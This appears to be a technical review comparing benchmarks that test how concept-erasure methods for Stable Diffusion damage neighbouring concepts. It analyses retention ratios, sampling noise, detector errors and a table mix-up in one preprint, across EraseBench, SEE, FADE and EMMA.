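| SLD | 0.497 | 0.68 | 79% | 0.720 | 94% |
| MACE | 0.022 | 0.56 | 66% | 0.620 | 81% |
| ESD | 0.017 | 0.35 | 41% | 0.572 | 75% |
| Receler | 0.007 | 0.10 | 12% | 0.528 | 69% |
| SA | 0.186 | 0.19 | 22% | 0.294 | 38% |

Receler keeps 12% of the neighbouring concepts on the short list and 69% on the long one. It had 8 hits in 80 images on the short list and 528 in 1,000 on the long one. This gap is too large to be chance, so it comes from the words on each list.

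The eight words are among the first most people would name as similar to Pikachu. If they are also among the hundred, as the paper's description implies, Receler must have scored about 0.57 on the other 92, about three quarters of the original model's 0.76, while nearly erasing the eight concepts closest to the target.

UCE's losses are smaller and even more concentrated. It had 750 hits on the full list against the original's 765, a net loss of 15 images. The eight words account for 13 of those. The other 92 words were almost unaffected, with 695 hits against 697.

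Neither list gives a definitive score. Moon and colleagues describe their eight words as the most representative examples, but they picked them for a case study of unintended removal, so these words may overstate the usual damage. The hundred words probably understate the damage to close neighbours, because the list includes words far from the target in meaning. For Mickey Mouse, it includes "king", which the paper describes as unrelated to him.

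Which list is better depends on what a developer most needs to keep. For an app that draws cartoon characters, the four character words are the most relevant evidence. On those, Receler had 3 hits in 40 images and the original model had 33. For a general picture generator, the longer list is more informative, since a loss of 31% across a hundred words would affect many more users than the loss of a few characters.

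On both lists, UCE, AC and SLD preserve the most, MACE comes fourth and ESD fifth. Only UCE and AC swap places at the top, and SA and Receler at the bottom. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the percentages.

The first column of the table is also needed to interpret the others. UCE and Receler both removed Pikachu from more than 99% of images, so UCE didn't achieve its higher precision by erasing less. AC and SLD kept most neighbours, but Pikachu still appeared in nearly half of their images.

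A fixed cut-off of a hundred words also makes scores hard to compare across targets. A dictionary has many words closely related to a famous painter but few closely related to Pikachu, so the hundredth-nearest word may be a more distant match for Pikachu than for the painter. Reporting the score separately for the ten nearest words and the other ninety would reduce this problem without more images. Other researchers choose neighbours from hand-made categories or by other measures of similarity.

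### Dividing by the original model's score

The original model scores 0.592 on average, so an edited model that scores 0.55 has lost very little. Comparing 0.55 with 1 instead would wrongly suggest that the edited model had lost nearly half of the neighbouring concepts.

The baseline may be low because Stable Diffusion v1.5 can't draw everything in WordNet and some words have no obvious picture. The detector also misses some concepts that are present.

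The instructions for the detector may lower the baseline further. Suppose the original model succeeds with a word in 30% of images. There is a $0.7^3$, or about 34%, chance that all three reference images fail, and when they do, the answer is "wrong" even if the fourth image is good. This affects original and edited models alike, but it lowers the scores of words that the original model often fails on.

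The baseline also varies widely between targets. It is 0.765 on the words neighbouring Pikachu but only 0.350 on those neighbouring Luigi. The score was 0.293 after UCE erased Luigi and 0.572 after ESD erased Pikachu. UCE did less damage, even though ESD's score is almost twice as high, because UCE kept 84% of the original model's score and ESD kept 75%.

Moon and colleagues publish the scores without these ratios, but readers can compute them from the tables:

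$$R = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}}{P_{\text{original}}}$$

This ratio gives more weight to words the original model drew well. If the original succeeded nine times out of ten with "minion" and one time out of ten with an obscure plant, losing minions lowers $R$ nine times as much as losing the plant. That is sensible, because the original had little ability to draw the plant.

It is better to add up the hits for all the words before dividing than to average a separate ratio for each word. With separate ratios, a word that goes from one hit to two would count as 200%, although the difference is only one image, and a word with no hits at the start would have no ratio.

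### Ten images per word

Ten images are too few to measure the damage to a single word. If the true success rate is $p$ and the tester generates $n$ images, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $n = 10$, this is about 0.13, so a word the model can draw eight times out of ten will often score 0.7 or 0.9 by chance.

The difference between two models' scores includes the noise of both. If the true rate is 0.8 before and after the edit, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18, assuming independent samples. A change of one or two images is therefore weak evidence that the edit affected the word, and a change of about four is needed to suggest that it did.

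Chance is probably why some words seem to improve after erasure. In the Pikachu study, "bunny" rose from 0.8 to 1.0 with UCE, and "stitch" rose from 0.7 to 0.9 with AC. The rise for "bunny" does not show that erasing Pikachu makes a model better at drawing rabbits, because even if the true rate stayed at 0.8, a second set of ten images would beat the first about 39% of the time. Five of the study's 56 comparisons showed an improvement, none by more than two images.

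Using the same random seeds for both models can reduce this noise. The seed fixes the random starting point from which a model generates a picture, so a small edit to the weights will often leave the picture nearly the same. The sample pictures that Moon and colleagues published for each word share a seed across models. If the full test also shares seeds, the differences should be less noisy for small edits than these calculations suggest.

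Averaging over a hundred words solves most of the problem. With 1,000 images, the standard error is at most 0.016. Across five repeats of the unsafe-content test with different seeds, the standard deviations of the pinpoint-ness scores were between 0.009 and 0.016, consistent with this limit.

Some of the published differences are too small to interpret. UCE's 98% retention for Pikachu comes from a net loss of 15 images in 1,000, and the standard error of that difference is up to about 19 images, so the true loss on the hundred words could easily be zero. The loss on the eight hand-picked words, from 68 hits to 55, is about two and a half standard errors, so it is more likely to be real, although hand-picking the words makes that less certain.

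The same caution applies to the overall ranking. UCE leads AC by only 0.007, hardly more than the sampling error in that gap, so a different set of seeds might reverse their order. The gap between either method and Receler, at 0.316, is far too large for different seeds to close.

Generating more images per word would make these measurements more precise, but it wouldn't correct for a poor choice of words. For example, a test with a thousand images each of "king" and "clown" would measure the damage to those two concepts precisely, but it wouldn't measure the damage to Minnie Mouse.

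### When the detector is wrong

Moon and colleagues checked their detector, InternVL, on two collections of labelled pictures. The first had about 90 images of each of five Disney characters. InternVL recognised the right character in 83.2% of cases and wrongly reported a character in 1.5% of cases where it was absent. The second had 1,000 generated images for each of several artistic styles, such as Impressionism and Surrealism. InternVL recognised 82.5% of these and raised false alarms in 4.7% of cases.

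A detector that misses one character in six looks too unreliable for this purpose. But most of the error cancels when the tester divides by the original model's score. Let $p$ be the true share of images that contain the concept, $t$ the detector's hit rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The measured share $q$ is then

$$q = tp + f(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

Dividing the corrected value for the edited model by the corrected value for the original leaves

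$$R_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{q_{\text{edited}} - f}{q_{\text{original}} - f}$$

The hit rate $t$ cancels out of the ratio, so a detector that misses many bananas doesn't change the result as long as it misses the same proportion of each model's bananas.

Correcting with the error rates for characters raises the original model's overall score from 0.592 to about 0.71, so the detector's misses could account for a fair part of its gap from a perfect score. But the retention ratios barely change. UCE goes from 90.4% to 90.1%, Receler from 53.4% to 52.2%, and SA from 22.1% to 20.1%.

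False alarms matter most for the methods that do the most damage, because those methods have fewer hits and false alarms make up a larger share of them. With the higher false-alarm rate of 4.7% for styles, SA would fall to about 15% and UCE to about 90%. The order of the methods doesn't depend on the two rates, as long as both are the same for every model and the detector finds a concept more often when it is present than when it is absent.

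Moon and colleagues acknowledge concerns about using a large model as a judge, but argue that its scores still show meaningful relative differences even if their absolute values are imperfect. The algebra supports this argument only if the detector works the same way on images from different models.

That condition could fail if the edit makes the model's images blurrier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models draw bananas in 70% of their images, but the detector recognises 83.2% of the original model's bananas and only 70% of the edited model's blurrier ones, with 1.5% false alarms for both. The ratio would be 84% instead of 100%, so an edit that lowers image quality would look like one that removes concepts.

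Using references from the original model makes this more likely, because an edited model might draw recognisable bananas that differ from the original's in shape or setting, and a feature-by-feature comparison could penalise them. The validation doesn't rule this out, because it used existing image collections instead of comparing edited and unedited generators.

The validation also covers only characters and artistic styles, while the test uses many ordinary nouns. The published examples suggest that the detector recognises ordinary nouns more reliably. Moon and colleagues list sixteen neighbours of Van Gogh, Mickey Mouse, Taylor Swift and unsafe content, including "clown", "baby" and "photograph". The detector recorded hits in 144 of the original model's 160 images, or 90%. A detector with an 83% hit rate would be expected to score even a perfect generator at only about 83%.

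The sixteen words are hand-picked, so they can't establish the hit rate for ordinary nouns. That rate matters little if it is the same for the original and edited models. A more useful check, which the paper doesn't report, would be to have people label a few hundred images from the original and from each edited model, then compare the detector's errors between models.

An artist's name can refer to either the style or the person. In a sample output for Édouard Manet's style, the vision-language model classified the image as showing the concept. The matching features it listed included the sitter's beard, white shirt and seated pose as well as the brushwork and colours. The prompt had described Manet himself at a café, so the answer was partly about the man's resemblance to Manet. The same confusion is likely when his name is a neighbouring word, given the wording "a photo of manet".

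### Ambiguous words and words that belong to the target

Many of the published neighbours have more than one meaning. "Stitch" can mean a loop of thread or the blue alien in a Disney film, and "minion" can mean a servile follower or a small yellow creature. On Taylor Swift's list, "prince" could mean the pop star or a royal, and "madonna" could mean the pop star or the Virgin Mary.

In practice, the reference images determine which meaning of "prince" the test uses. If the original model draws a medieval prince, the detector looks for one, and an image of the singer would probably fail. This makes the score more consistent, but a reader still has to look at the reference images to interpret it. After MACE erased Taylor Swift, the rate for "prince" fell from 1.0 to 0.1. If the reference images show the singer, MACE damaged another pop star, but if they show a king's son, it damaged a concept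 with hardly any connection to Swift.

Some candidate words may belong to the target itself, as "mickey" does when the target is Mickey Mouse. This problem probably affects painters too, since "manet" is a candidate word and Manet is a target.

If the original model always succeeds with "manet" and the edited model never does, the score falls by 0.01. Manet's baseline is 0.579, so the retention ratio falls by about 1.7 percentage points. Three such words would lower it by about 5 points. That is enough to change the ranking of two methods with close scores, but far too little to explain results such as Receler's, which kept only about 10% of the score for Manet's neighbours.

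Removing the target's own names clearly improves the test, but removing every word that seems irrelevant would be a mistake, because some of these words reveal real damage. Van Gogh's list also includes "darwin" and "woolf", which most naturally refer to Charles Darwin and Virginia Woolf. Neither was a painter, and few people would think to test them after erasing Van Gogh.

Five of the seven methods reduced hits for "darwin" and "woolf" more than for the painters, "manet" and "renoir", and the difference was largest with UCE and MACE. In 20 images per pair, the original model had 19 hits for the painters and 18 for the other two. With UCE, the painters had 17 hits and the other two had 8. With MACE, the counts were 16 and 3. Both methods would have looked precise if the list had included only artists.

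This is the best argument for choosing words with CLIP. An automatic search finds concepts that are close in the vector space even when people see no connection, and those are often concepts that an edit can damage. But the average then mixes obviously related concepts, such as Minnie Mouse, with seemingly unrelated ones, such as kings and clowns. Publishing the result for every word along with the score would let readers check both kinds.

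### The conflict over celebrities and artists' styles

The preprint by Moon and colleagues contains two tables with incompatible results. In the summary table, the original model scores 0.482 for celebrities and 0.698 for artists' styles. In the appendix table, which lists every target separately, the two averages are swapped. They are also swapped for all seven edited models.

The summary and the appendix give different results for erasing a celebrity. In the summary, UCE scores 0.371 against a baseline of 0.482, so it keeps 77% of the neighbouring concepts. In the appendix, it scores 0.696 against 0.698 and keeps nearly all of them. The most precise method also changes, because AC keeps 89% in the summary, more than UCE, but 97% in the appendix, slightly less than UCE.

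The error is almost certainly in the preprint's appendix. Moon and colleagues published the paper at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, in October 2025, and the detailed table accompanying that version matches the summary, with 0.482 for celebrities and 0.698 for styles.

Somebody seems to have put the painters' results under the celebrities' names. All ten of the original model's celebrity scores in the preprint's appendix match the painters' scores in the later table. The fourth, 0.579, is in David Beckham's column but belongs to Édouard Manet, who comes fourth if the painters are sorted alphabetically by first name, ignoring the accent.

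Swapping the two category labels in the preprint's appendix doesn't fully correct it. The painter headings put Frida Kahlo fourth and Manet last, so Kahlo would get Manet's 0.579 instead of 0.827. The category averages would be right, but several painters would have another painter's score. The mistake doesn't affect the scores for characters such as Pikachu, or the overall averages, because celebrities and styles have equal weight in them.

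With the categories the right way round, the retention ratios are as follows.

| Method | Celebrities | Artists' styles | Characters | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 77% | nearly 100% | 87% | 94% |
| AC | 89% | 97% | 96% | 74% |
| SLD | 78% | 81% | 91% | 89% |
| MACE | 50% | 67% | 66% | 22% |
| Receler | 48% | 48% | 64% | 54% |
| ESD | 42% | 55% | 57% | 20% |
| SA | 21% | 18% | 34% | 16% |

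UCE ranks first on average, but AC spares more neighbouring concepts when the target is a celebrity or a character. For celebrities, AC leads by 12 percentage points but erases the target slightly less completely. The target still appears in 2.2% of AC's images, compared with 0.1% of UCE's. Someone who relied on the preprint's appendix would choose UCE on both counts and wouldn't know that it loses nearly a quarter of the neighbouring concepts.

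## Tests that pick the neighbouring concepts in other ways

Moon and colleagues used CLIP similarity to pick a target's neighbours from a dictionary. Other researchers have used lists from one category, relationships such as lock and key, a tree of object types, and the resemblance between generated pictures. The choice can change how well a method scores. UCE kept nearly all of the words close to a painter's name in Moon and colleagues' test, but it kept less than half of the original model's ability in a later test that asked for other painters' styles.

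### Fixed lists from one category

In the earliest tests, researchers erased one concept from a fixed list and checked the rest. According to Saha and colleagues, the paper that introduced ESD did this with ten object classes, and later papers, including those on UCE and MACE, followed the same protocol. MACE's specificity test also covers people and painters. For example, Lu and colleagues erased some celebrities and checked whether the model could still draw others.

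UnlearnCanvas, a 2024 benchmark of artistic styles and objects, reports two retention figures. If the target is a style, accuracy on the remaining styles measures retention within the domain, and accuracy on objects measures retention across domains. The split is useful because an edit can degrade every style and still leave objects such as horses and dogs recognisable.

Fixed lists are easy to score because one classifier can cover every concept. But sharing a category is weak evidence that two concepts are similar. A list of artists puts both Paul Cézanne and Andy Warhol next to Van Gogh, though only Cézanne painted much like him. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) compares nineteen other papers and puts MACE and UnlearnCanvas among those that test retention only on random concepts. By its count, only three test similar concepts: the papers on EraseBench, SEE and the benchmark by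 Moon and colleagues.

### EraseBench: neighbours by relationship

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) chose neighbours by how they relate to the target. Their benchmark, EraseBench, has more than 100 concepts and, according to the first version of the paper (*EraseBench*, 2025), more than 1,000 prompts.

For each object, a language model suggested concepts entangled with it, along with paraphrases such as "kitten" for "cat". People then removed any concept that image generators drew badly. Another language model wrote more than ten prompts per concept, from "A tiger." to long descriptions of a tiger in a mountain landscape. The researchers generated ten images for each prompt, giving at least a hundred per concept, compared with ten in Moon and colleagues' test.

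They erased the targets from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with five methods and used CLIP as the detector. For each picture, CLIP picks the closest label from a list. The table gives the original model's success rate on the neighbours and each method's retention ratio, calculated from the published scores.

| Relationship | Example | Original model | UCE | MACE | ESD | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
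| Objects that look alike | cat, tiger | 85% | 97% | 78% | 78% | 76% | 77% |
| Artists with similar styles | Van Gogh, Cézanne | 69% | 88% | 71% | 58% | 40% | 33% |
| "Subset–superset" | goldfish, guppy | 92% | 95% | 73% | 71% | 65% | 40% |
| Things people name as a pair | lock, key | 89% | 97% | 80% | 80% | 73% | 65% |

All five methods damaged similar artists the most. Receler kept 77% of its success with similar-looking objects but only a third with artists, so a test on objects alone would have made it look much better.

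UCE preserved the most in every row, as it did on average in Moon and colleagues' benchmark. It also erased the least. When the erased concept was an object, CLIP still recognised it in 42% of UCE's images, compared with 8% of Receler's.

The choice of neighbours matters because a test that uses only unrelated concepts can miss damage to similar ones. When the target was a cat, a goat or a seal, models erased with any of the five methods still drew a house and a hot-air balloon every time. Yet after Receler erased "cat", the model's success rate fell from 100% to 27% for tigers and from 94% to 12% for lynxes.

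Averages over close neighbours can also hide a loss. When UCE erased "goat", its success rate fell from 99% to 96% for bighorn sheep, but from 99% to 37% for ordinary sheep. UCE had the best averages of any method, yet only Receler did worse on ordinary sheep.

Testing pairs such as lock and key reveals damage that a search for lookalikes would miss. A key doesn't look much like a lock, but people often mention or photograph them together. Erasing "lock" reduced success with keys from 98% to 83% for UCE, 50% for MACE and 30% for Receler.

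The name of the "subset–superset" category is misleading, because most of its neighbours are siblings of the target, such as an alligator for a crocodile or an espresso for a latte. A superset test would erase "goldfish" and then ask for a fish. The published list also gives "violin" as a neighbour of "emerald", which is presumably a copying error.

The detector is a more serious problem. CLIP recognised a seal in 53% of the original model's images of seals, but in 74% after UCE had erased "seal", and in 68% after ESD had. Erasure is unlikely to have made the models better at drawing seals. CLIP probably matched many of the original pictures to "harbor seal" or "fur seal" instead of plain "seal". Overlapping labels could affect the scores for neighbours in the same way, so results for individual words need some caution.

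### When the neighbour survives but looks worse

EraseBench also measures image quality, which a count of recognisable neighbours leaves out. Amara and colleagues used RAHF, a model trained on people's ratings of generated images, to score visible distortions. Higher scores mean fewer distortions. Erasing "cat" lowered the score from 87.7 to 72.4 for UCE, 73.5 for MACE and 74.6 for AdvUnlearn. UCE preserved the most neighbours, but its images were slightly more distorted than those from the other two methods.

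A small study with human judges found the same weakness. Eleven people from the researchers' institution each compared 50 pairs of images of non-erased concepts, with one image in each pair from the original model and the other from a model edited with UCE. According to the paper's first version, they preferred the original's overall quality in 74.2% of answers. When asked which image fitted its label better, they preferred the original in 55.6% of answers and had no preference in 40.9%. So editing with UCE usually leaves a non-erased concept, such as a tiger, recognisable but often lowers the quality of the image.

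Gecko, another of the benchmark's measures, uses a language model to write questions about a prompt and answer them from the image. Its score averages over details, which can understate the damage. After MACE erased "cat", for example, an image generated for a prompt about a tiger on a rocky outcrop scored 50 out of 100 because it showed the mountains and the sky, even though the tiger was missing. MACE's overall score for non-erased concepts fell by about 10 points, but its score on questions about whether a similar-looking object was present fell by 22 points, from 89.0% to 67.1%.

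### SEE: a tree of objects and attributes

Saha and colleagues built the SEE benchmark from their tree of 79 objects. Each attribute (size, colour or material) has three values. An object therefore has 1 plain prompt, 9 with one attribute, 27 with two and 27 with three, such as "small red wooden car". That makes 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. At four images per prompt, each model must generate 20,224 images.

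The tree determines which concepts should disappear and which should survive, and SEE adds two measures of how close each concept is to the target. One is the CLIP similarity between the concept's phrase and the target's. The other is the number of attributes to add, remove or replace to turn one phrase into the other, so "red car" is one step from both "car" and "blue car".

The researchers tested six methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, including two that Moon and colleagues didn't cover: RECE, a closed-form method, and SPM, which adds small trained modules to the network. The scores below use CLIP as the detector. Three vision-language models gave similar results.

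| Model | Prompts in the erase set that still show the concept (lower is better) | Prompts in the preserve set that succeed (higher is better) | Attribute appears on the wrong object (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
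| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

The first side effect is damage to neighbouring concepts. In the preserve set, success rises with distance from the target. In one example, none of the six models edited to erase "blue couch" could draw a blue chair. Testing concepts like "blue chair" is a strength of SEE's design, because a list of plain nouns wouldn't include them.

The second side effect is that the model can still generate the target when prompted for its sub-concepts. Someone who erases "vehicle" presumably wants to erase cars and buses too. But after that erasure, prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle in 91.6% to 95.4% of cases, depending on the method, compared with 95.7% for the original model. The edits had removed little beyond the response to the word "vehicle" itself. In seven of the eleven broad classes, every method failed in this way more than 80% of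 the time.

This is a failure to erase the concept completely. Saha and colleagues also found that erasing all the variants of an object one after another removed it more fully than erasing them all at once, but each additional edit could damage a neighbouring concept.

The third side effect is that attributes leak to other objects. Each prompt in this test gives the target an attribute and then names a second object without one, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. After "couch" is erased, the plant may come out blue. In another example, given a prompt with a wooden bench and a bird, a model with "bench" erased drew a wooden bird. The original model already makes this mistake in 35% of images, and erasure raises that rate by between 17 percentage points (UCE) and 26 (SPM).

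### FADE: neighbours by visual likeness

Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, looked for neighbours in the model's own pictures. They call the problem "adjacency". Their test accompanies an erasure method, FADE, and uses datasets of dog breeds, flowers and birds, plus ImageNet. Many classes in these datasets, such as the breeds of retriever, differ only in small details.

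The test finds the neighbours by having the original model generate a set of images for every class in the collection. An image encoder converts each image into a vector, and the test averages the vectors for each class. It then picks the $K$ classes whose averages have the highest cosine similarity to the target's average. This method doesn't require a dictionary or tree, but it can only pick neighbours from the collection. If the target is a golden retriever and the collection is all dogs, the test can't detect damage to wolves or teddy bears.

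Thakral and colleagues support this choice with a theorem. If the features are independent within each class, a nearest-neighbour classifier approaches Naive Bayes as the number of samples grows. This is a reason to trust feature similarity for telling classes apart, but experiments are still needed to show whether the most similar classes are the ones an edit will damage.

The score combines erasing accuracy $A_{\mathrm{er}}$, which is higher when more of the target has gone, with average accuracy on the neighbours, $\hat{A}_{\mathrm{adj}}$:

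$$\mathrm{ERB} = \frac{2\,A_{\mathrm{er}}\,\hat{A}_{\mathrm{adj}}}{A_{\mathrm{er}} + \hat{A}_{\mathrm{adj}} + \eta}$$

Here $\eta$ is a constant, presumably a tiny one that prevents division by zero. An untouched model and one that produces only noise both score close to zero. But a method that erases the target completely and keeps half the neighbours scores about 0.67, the same as one that achieves two thirds on both erasure and preservation. Readers still need the two accuracies to tell these methods apart.

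The tests covered three targets in each of the three specialised collections and four in ImageNet. Thakral and colleagues compared FADE with ESD, AC, SPM, Receler and Forget-Me-Not, a fine-tuning method that weakens attention to the target. They report that FADE improved retention by at least 12% over earlier methods. However, FADE was trained to protect the same neighbours that the test scores, and the other methods weren't given a list of them. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how FADE would do on neighbours it wasn't trained to protect.

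### EMMA: similar and random concepts side by side

Wei and colleagues tested both kinds of retention with the same models and detectors. Their benchmark, *EMMA*, covers 206 targets: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and 7 kinds of unsafe content. It measures erasure, retention, efficiency, image quality and social bias. It has 12 metrics according to its abstract for CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, but the preprint lists 13.

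Two of the metrics measure retention. One uses 10 or 15 concepts drawn at random from the target's domain. The other uses the five concepts in that domain that ChatGPT lists as most similar to the target, such as "motorbike" for "bicycle". The neighbours of unsafe content would also be unsafe, so for those targets the random concepts are ordinary objects and the similar ones are harmless things that look like the target. The researchers generate 30 images per prompt and use a separate classifier for each domain.

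The next table gives retention ratios calculated from the published scores.

| Target | ESD, random | ESD, similar | UCE, random | UCE, similar | MACE, random | MACE, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 93% | 79% | 99% | 91% | 97% | 84% |
| Celebrities | 99% | 83% | 110% | 99% | 114% | 109% |
| Artists' styles | 46% | 29% | 59% | 44% | 92% | 85% |
| Logos | 71% | 69% | 88% | 85% | 85% | 89% |

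For objects, all three methods look nearly harmless on random concepts but reduce the model's success on similar ones by 9% to 21%. The gap is small for logos, possibly because the original model succeeds in drawing them only about 40% of the time. For styles, ESD and UCE do great damage to random artists as well as similar ones.

Forget-Me-Not is an exception to the usual pattern because it damaged random objects more than similar ones. It was the only method that Wei and colleagues ran on Stable Diffusion v2.1, where the original model succeeds with about 93% of objects. After editing, success fell to 75.0% for random objects and 80.3% for similar ones, although the method had erased hardly any targets. An edit can therefore do damage that isn't concentrated near the target, and a test with only close neighbours would understate it.

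AC kept almost 100% of similar objects, but it still drew the target in more than four fifths of the images whose prompts named it, so the high retention isn't evidence of precision.

Some ratios exceed 100%, although erasing a celebrity is unlikely to improve a model's portraits of other celebrities. Some of the apparent improvement may come from the image-generation settings, which differed between methods, rather than from the edit. For example, UCE used its own sampling procedure, and AC, which also exceeded 100% for celebrities, used more computation for each image. Generating the original model's images with each method's settings would provide a fairer baseline.

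Wei and colleagues also checked their detectors on images from edited models, a check that Moon and colleagues don't report. They erased four objects with MACE, UCE and ESD, and labelled 50 images by hand for each object and method. The classifier they chose for objects was right on 97.0% of images from the original model but only 67.8% of those from the edited models. CLIP's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 50.7%. EraseBench uses CLIP as its detector, and SEE uses it as one of its detectors.

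These images came from prompts for the erased object, so many probably showed something half-erased, which is hard for anyone to classify. Errors on neighbours may be less common. Even so, the result weakens the assumption that a detector makes the same errors on both models, so the errors cancel in the retention ratio.

### Where the tests disagree

SEE and EMMA use the same 79 objects and the same version of Stable Diffusion, but they report very different amounts of damage from erasure. In SEE, MACE keeps 60% of the original model's success on the preserve set. In EMMA, it keeps 97% on random objects and 84% on similar ones. The detectors' errors and the prompts could each explain part of this gap. All but one of SEE's 64 prompts per object include an attribute, and an edited model may fail on "a small red wooden bus" even if it can draw a bus. Treating SEE's 60% as the chance that an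 ordinary request succeeds would therefore be risky. The finding that damage is worst close to the target is more secure, because results from EraseBench and EMMA mostly support it.

The results for celebrities depend even more on the test. In Moon and colleagues' benchmark, MACE kept only half of the words near a celebrity's name. In EMMA, it did better on similar celebrities than the original model. Both results could be correct, since one test uses dictionary words such as "prince" and the other uses famous people. When MACE erased Van Gogh, it also harmed "darwin" and "woolf" far more than the painters, so it may protect members of the target's category better than other nearby words.

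UCE has the opposite problem with painters. Its retention drops to 44% when the prompt asks for the artist's style, as EMMA's prompt does, instead of "a photo of manet". EraseBench also tests similar artists, but there UCE scores 88% and MACE 71%, whereas MACE leads with 85% on EMMA. The two tests use different artists, detectors and settings for the methods, and the published results can't show which of these differences explains the disagreement. Neither test alone is a sound basis for choosing between UCE and MACE to erase a style.

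### Choosing neighbours for a given target

Each way of choosing neighbours leaves out some kinds of damage.

| Choice of neighbours | Damage it can detect | Damage it can miss | Most suitable targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness in CLIP's space, from a dictionary | Losses nobody would think to look for, such as Darwin after Van Gogh | People and characters without a dictionary entry | Any target, as a broad search |
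| A list from one category | Loss of other celebrities, artists or logos | Damage outside the category, or to a few close members | Celebrities and artists |
| Named relationships | Loss of partners and lookalikes, such as a key or a tiger | Relationships that nobody listed | Characters and unsafe content |
| A hierarchy | Loss of sibling objects and shared attributes | Damage that crosses branches of the tree, if only siblings are tested | Everyday objects |
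| Likeness of generated pictures | Loss of things that look alike but have unrelated names | Things with similar names that look different | Breeds, species and products |

For Mickey Mouse, it is best to start with a short list of related characters, because users will ask for Minnie and Donald Duck. The hundred dictionary words are a useful addition, with their results reported separately.

For a celebrity, the list of neighbours should include people who look similar and people who share a name, because a list based only on looks might leave out Bill Murray when the erased concept is Bill Clinton. For a painter, the prompts should ask for other artists' styles, and the detector should be able to recognise a style.

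The most informative neighbours for unsafe content are harmless concepts that resemble it. EraseBench pairs nudity with the Venus de Milo, and fighting with boxing. In EMMA, after erasing unsafe content, ESD kept 97% of its success on random objects but only 76% on harmless concepts that resemble the erased content. A developer who tested only random objects would conclude that the edit had done almost no damage to other concepts.

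Another approach is to measure the damage to every concept in a collection before deciding which ones count as neighbours. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) erases one concept at a time and records the effect on all the others in a matrix. Erasing any other concept damaged two concepts, "bell cote" and "oboe". The original model generated these two successfully only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others.

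If weakly learned concepts are generally this fragile, EraseBench's rule of removing concepts that generators draw badly makes erasure look safer than it is. The rule is still useful, because a concept that the original model can't draw at all provides no evidence of damage. Keeping concepts with middling success rates and reporting them separately would preserve that benefit without hiding the fragile cases. The drawback of the full matrix is that it requires a separate erasure for every concept in the collection.

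### A common toolkit, but no common list

Much of the disagreement between these tests comes from differences in settings, which shared software could reduce. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library, current to September 2026, that runs twelve erasure methods on a common pipeline, nearly all of them on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Two of its nine metrics concern retention.

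One of these, UA-IRA, scores the model on prompts the user supplies. It tests neighbours only if the user includes them, so a list of houses and balloons would again produce a misleadingly high score. The other, ERR, comes from an earlier unlearning competition. Mansi and colleagues describe it as an erasure–retention metric but don't specify which concepts it covers or describe any built-in procedure for finding neighbours.

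The library's public leaderboard compares all twelve methods only on erasing nudity, so it doesn't show how well they spare characters, celebrities or styles. A researcher could measure pinpoint-ness with the library by loading the neighbours from EraseBench or EMMA as the prompts for UA-IRA.

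## Damage to the rest of a prompt that names the erased concept

After an editor erases Sonic the Hedgehog, users will still type his name. Moon and colleagues use a prompt that asks for Sonic in sunglasses, sitting on a rock by a lake with a fish in it. The model should leave out Sonic but still draw the sunglasses, rock, lake and fish. A pinpoint-ness test can't detect whether these are lost, because its prompts name only the neighbouring concept. A model may draw a good fish when the prompt asks only for a fish, yet leave it out whenever the prompt includes "Sonic".

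The text encoder makes this kind of damage likely because it leaves traces of Sonic in the vectors for the other words. An edit that clears those traces may also change the sunglasses.

### Selective alignment

Moon and colleagues call the ability to remove only the target from such a prompt "selective alignment". For each target, they randomly sample 1,000 of the roughly 10,000 prompts they wrote for it. A language model lists the physical objects in each prompt, leaving out the target, and writes a question about each one, such as whether the image contains a fish. A vision-language model then answers the questions for the generated image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

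| Model | Celebrities | Artists' styles | Characters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.555 | 0.570 | 0.566 | 0.564 |
| AC | 0.587 | 0.602 | 0.613 | 0.601 |
| UCE | 0.576 | 0.601 | 0.553 | 0.577 |
| SLD | 0.576 | 0.558 | 0.573 | 0.569 |
| MACE | 0.544 | 0.560 | 0.594 | 0.566 |
| ESD | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| SA | 0.482 | 0.516 | 0.525 | 0.508 |
| Receler | 0.470 | 0.506 | 0.514 | 0.497 |

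The damage is much smaller than the damage to neighbours. Even Receler, the worst of the seven, keeps 88% of the original model's score.

Four of the edited models score higher than the original. Moon and colleagues suggest that this is because Stable Diffusion struggles with prompts that contain many things, and a model that leaves out a target such as Sonic has one fewer thing to draw.

The results for Pikachu fit this explanation. The original model draws only 37% of the other objects in prompts that name him, its lowest score for any character. After MACE removes him from nearly every image, the figure is 73%. Pikachu alone accounts for MACE's lead over the original model on characters. On the other nine characters, MACE averages 57.9% and the original averages 58.8%.

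But the explanation can't fully account for AC's score of 0.682 for Pikachu, who still appears in 48% of its images. If AC's images without Pikachu contain 73% of the other objects, as MACE's do, then its images with him must contain about 62% of them, far more than the original model's do. So AC probably also makes Pikachu displace fewer of the other objects in the images where he remains, perhaps by making him smaller or less dominant.

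A target style can lower the original model's score even though it adds no object to the picture. The original model scores lowest, 0.345, on prompts for Piet Mondrian, who is best known for grids of coloured rectangles. It is hard to paint a recognisable fish in that style. UCE scores 0.434 on the same prompts, probably in part because fewer of its pictures look like Mondrians.

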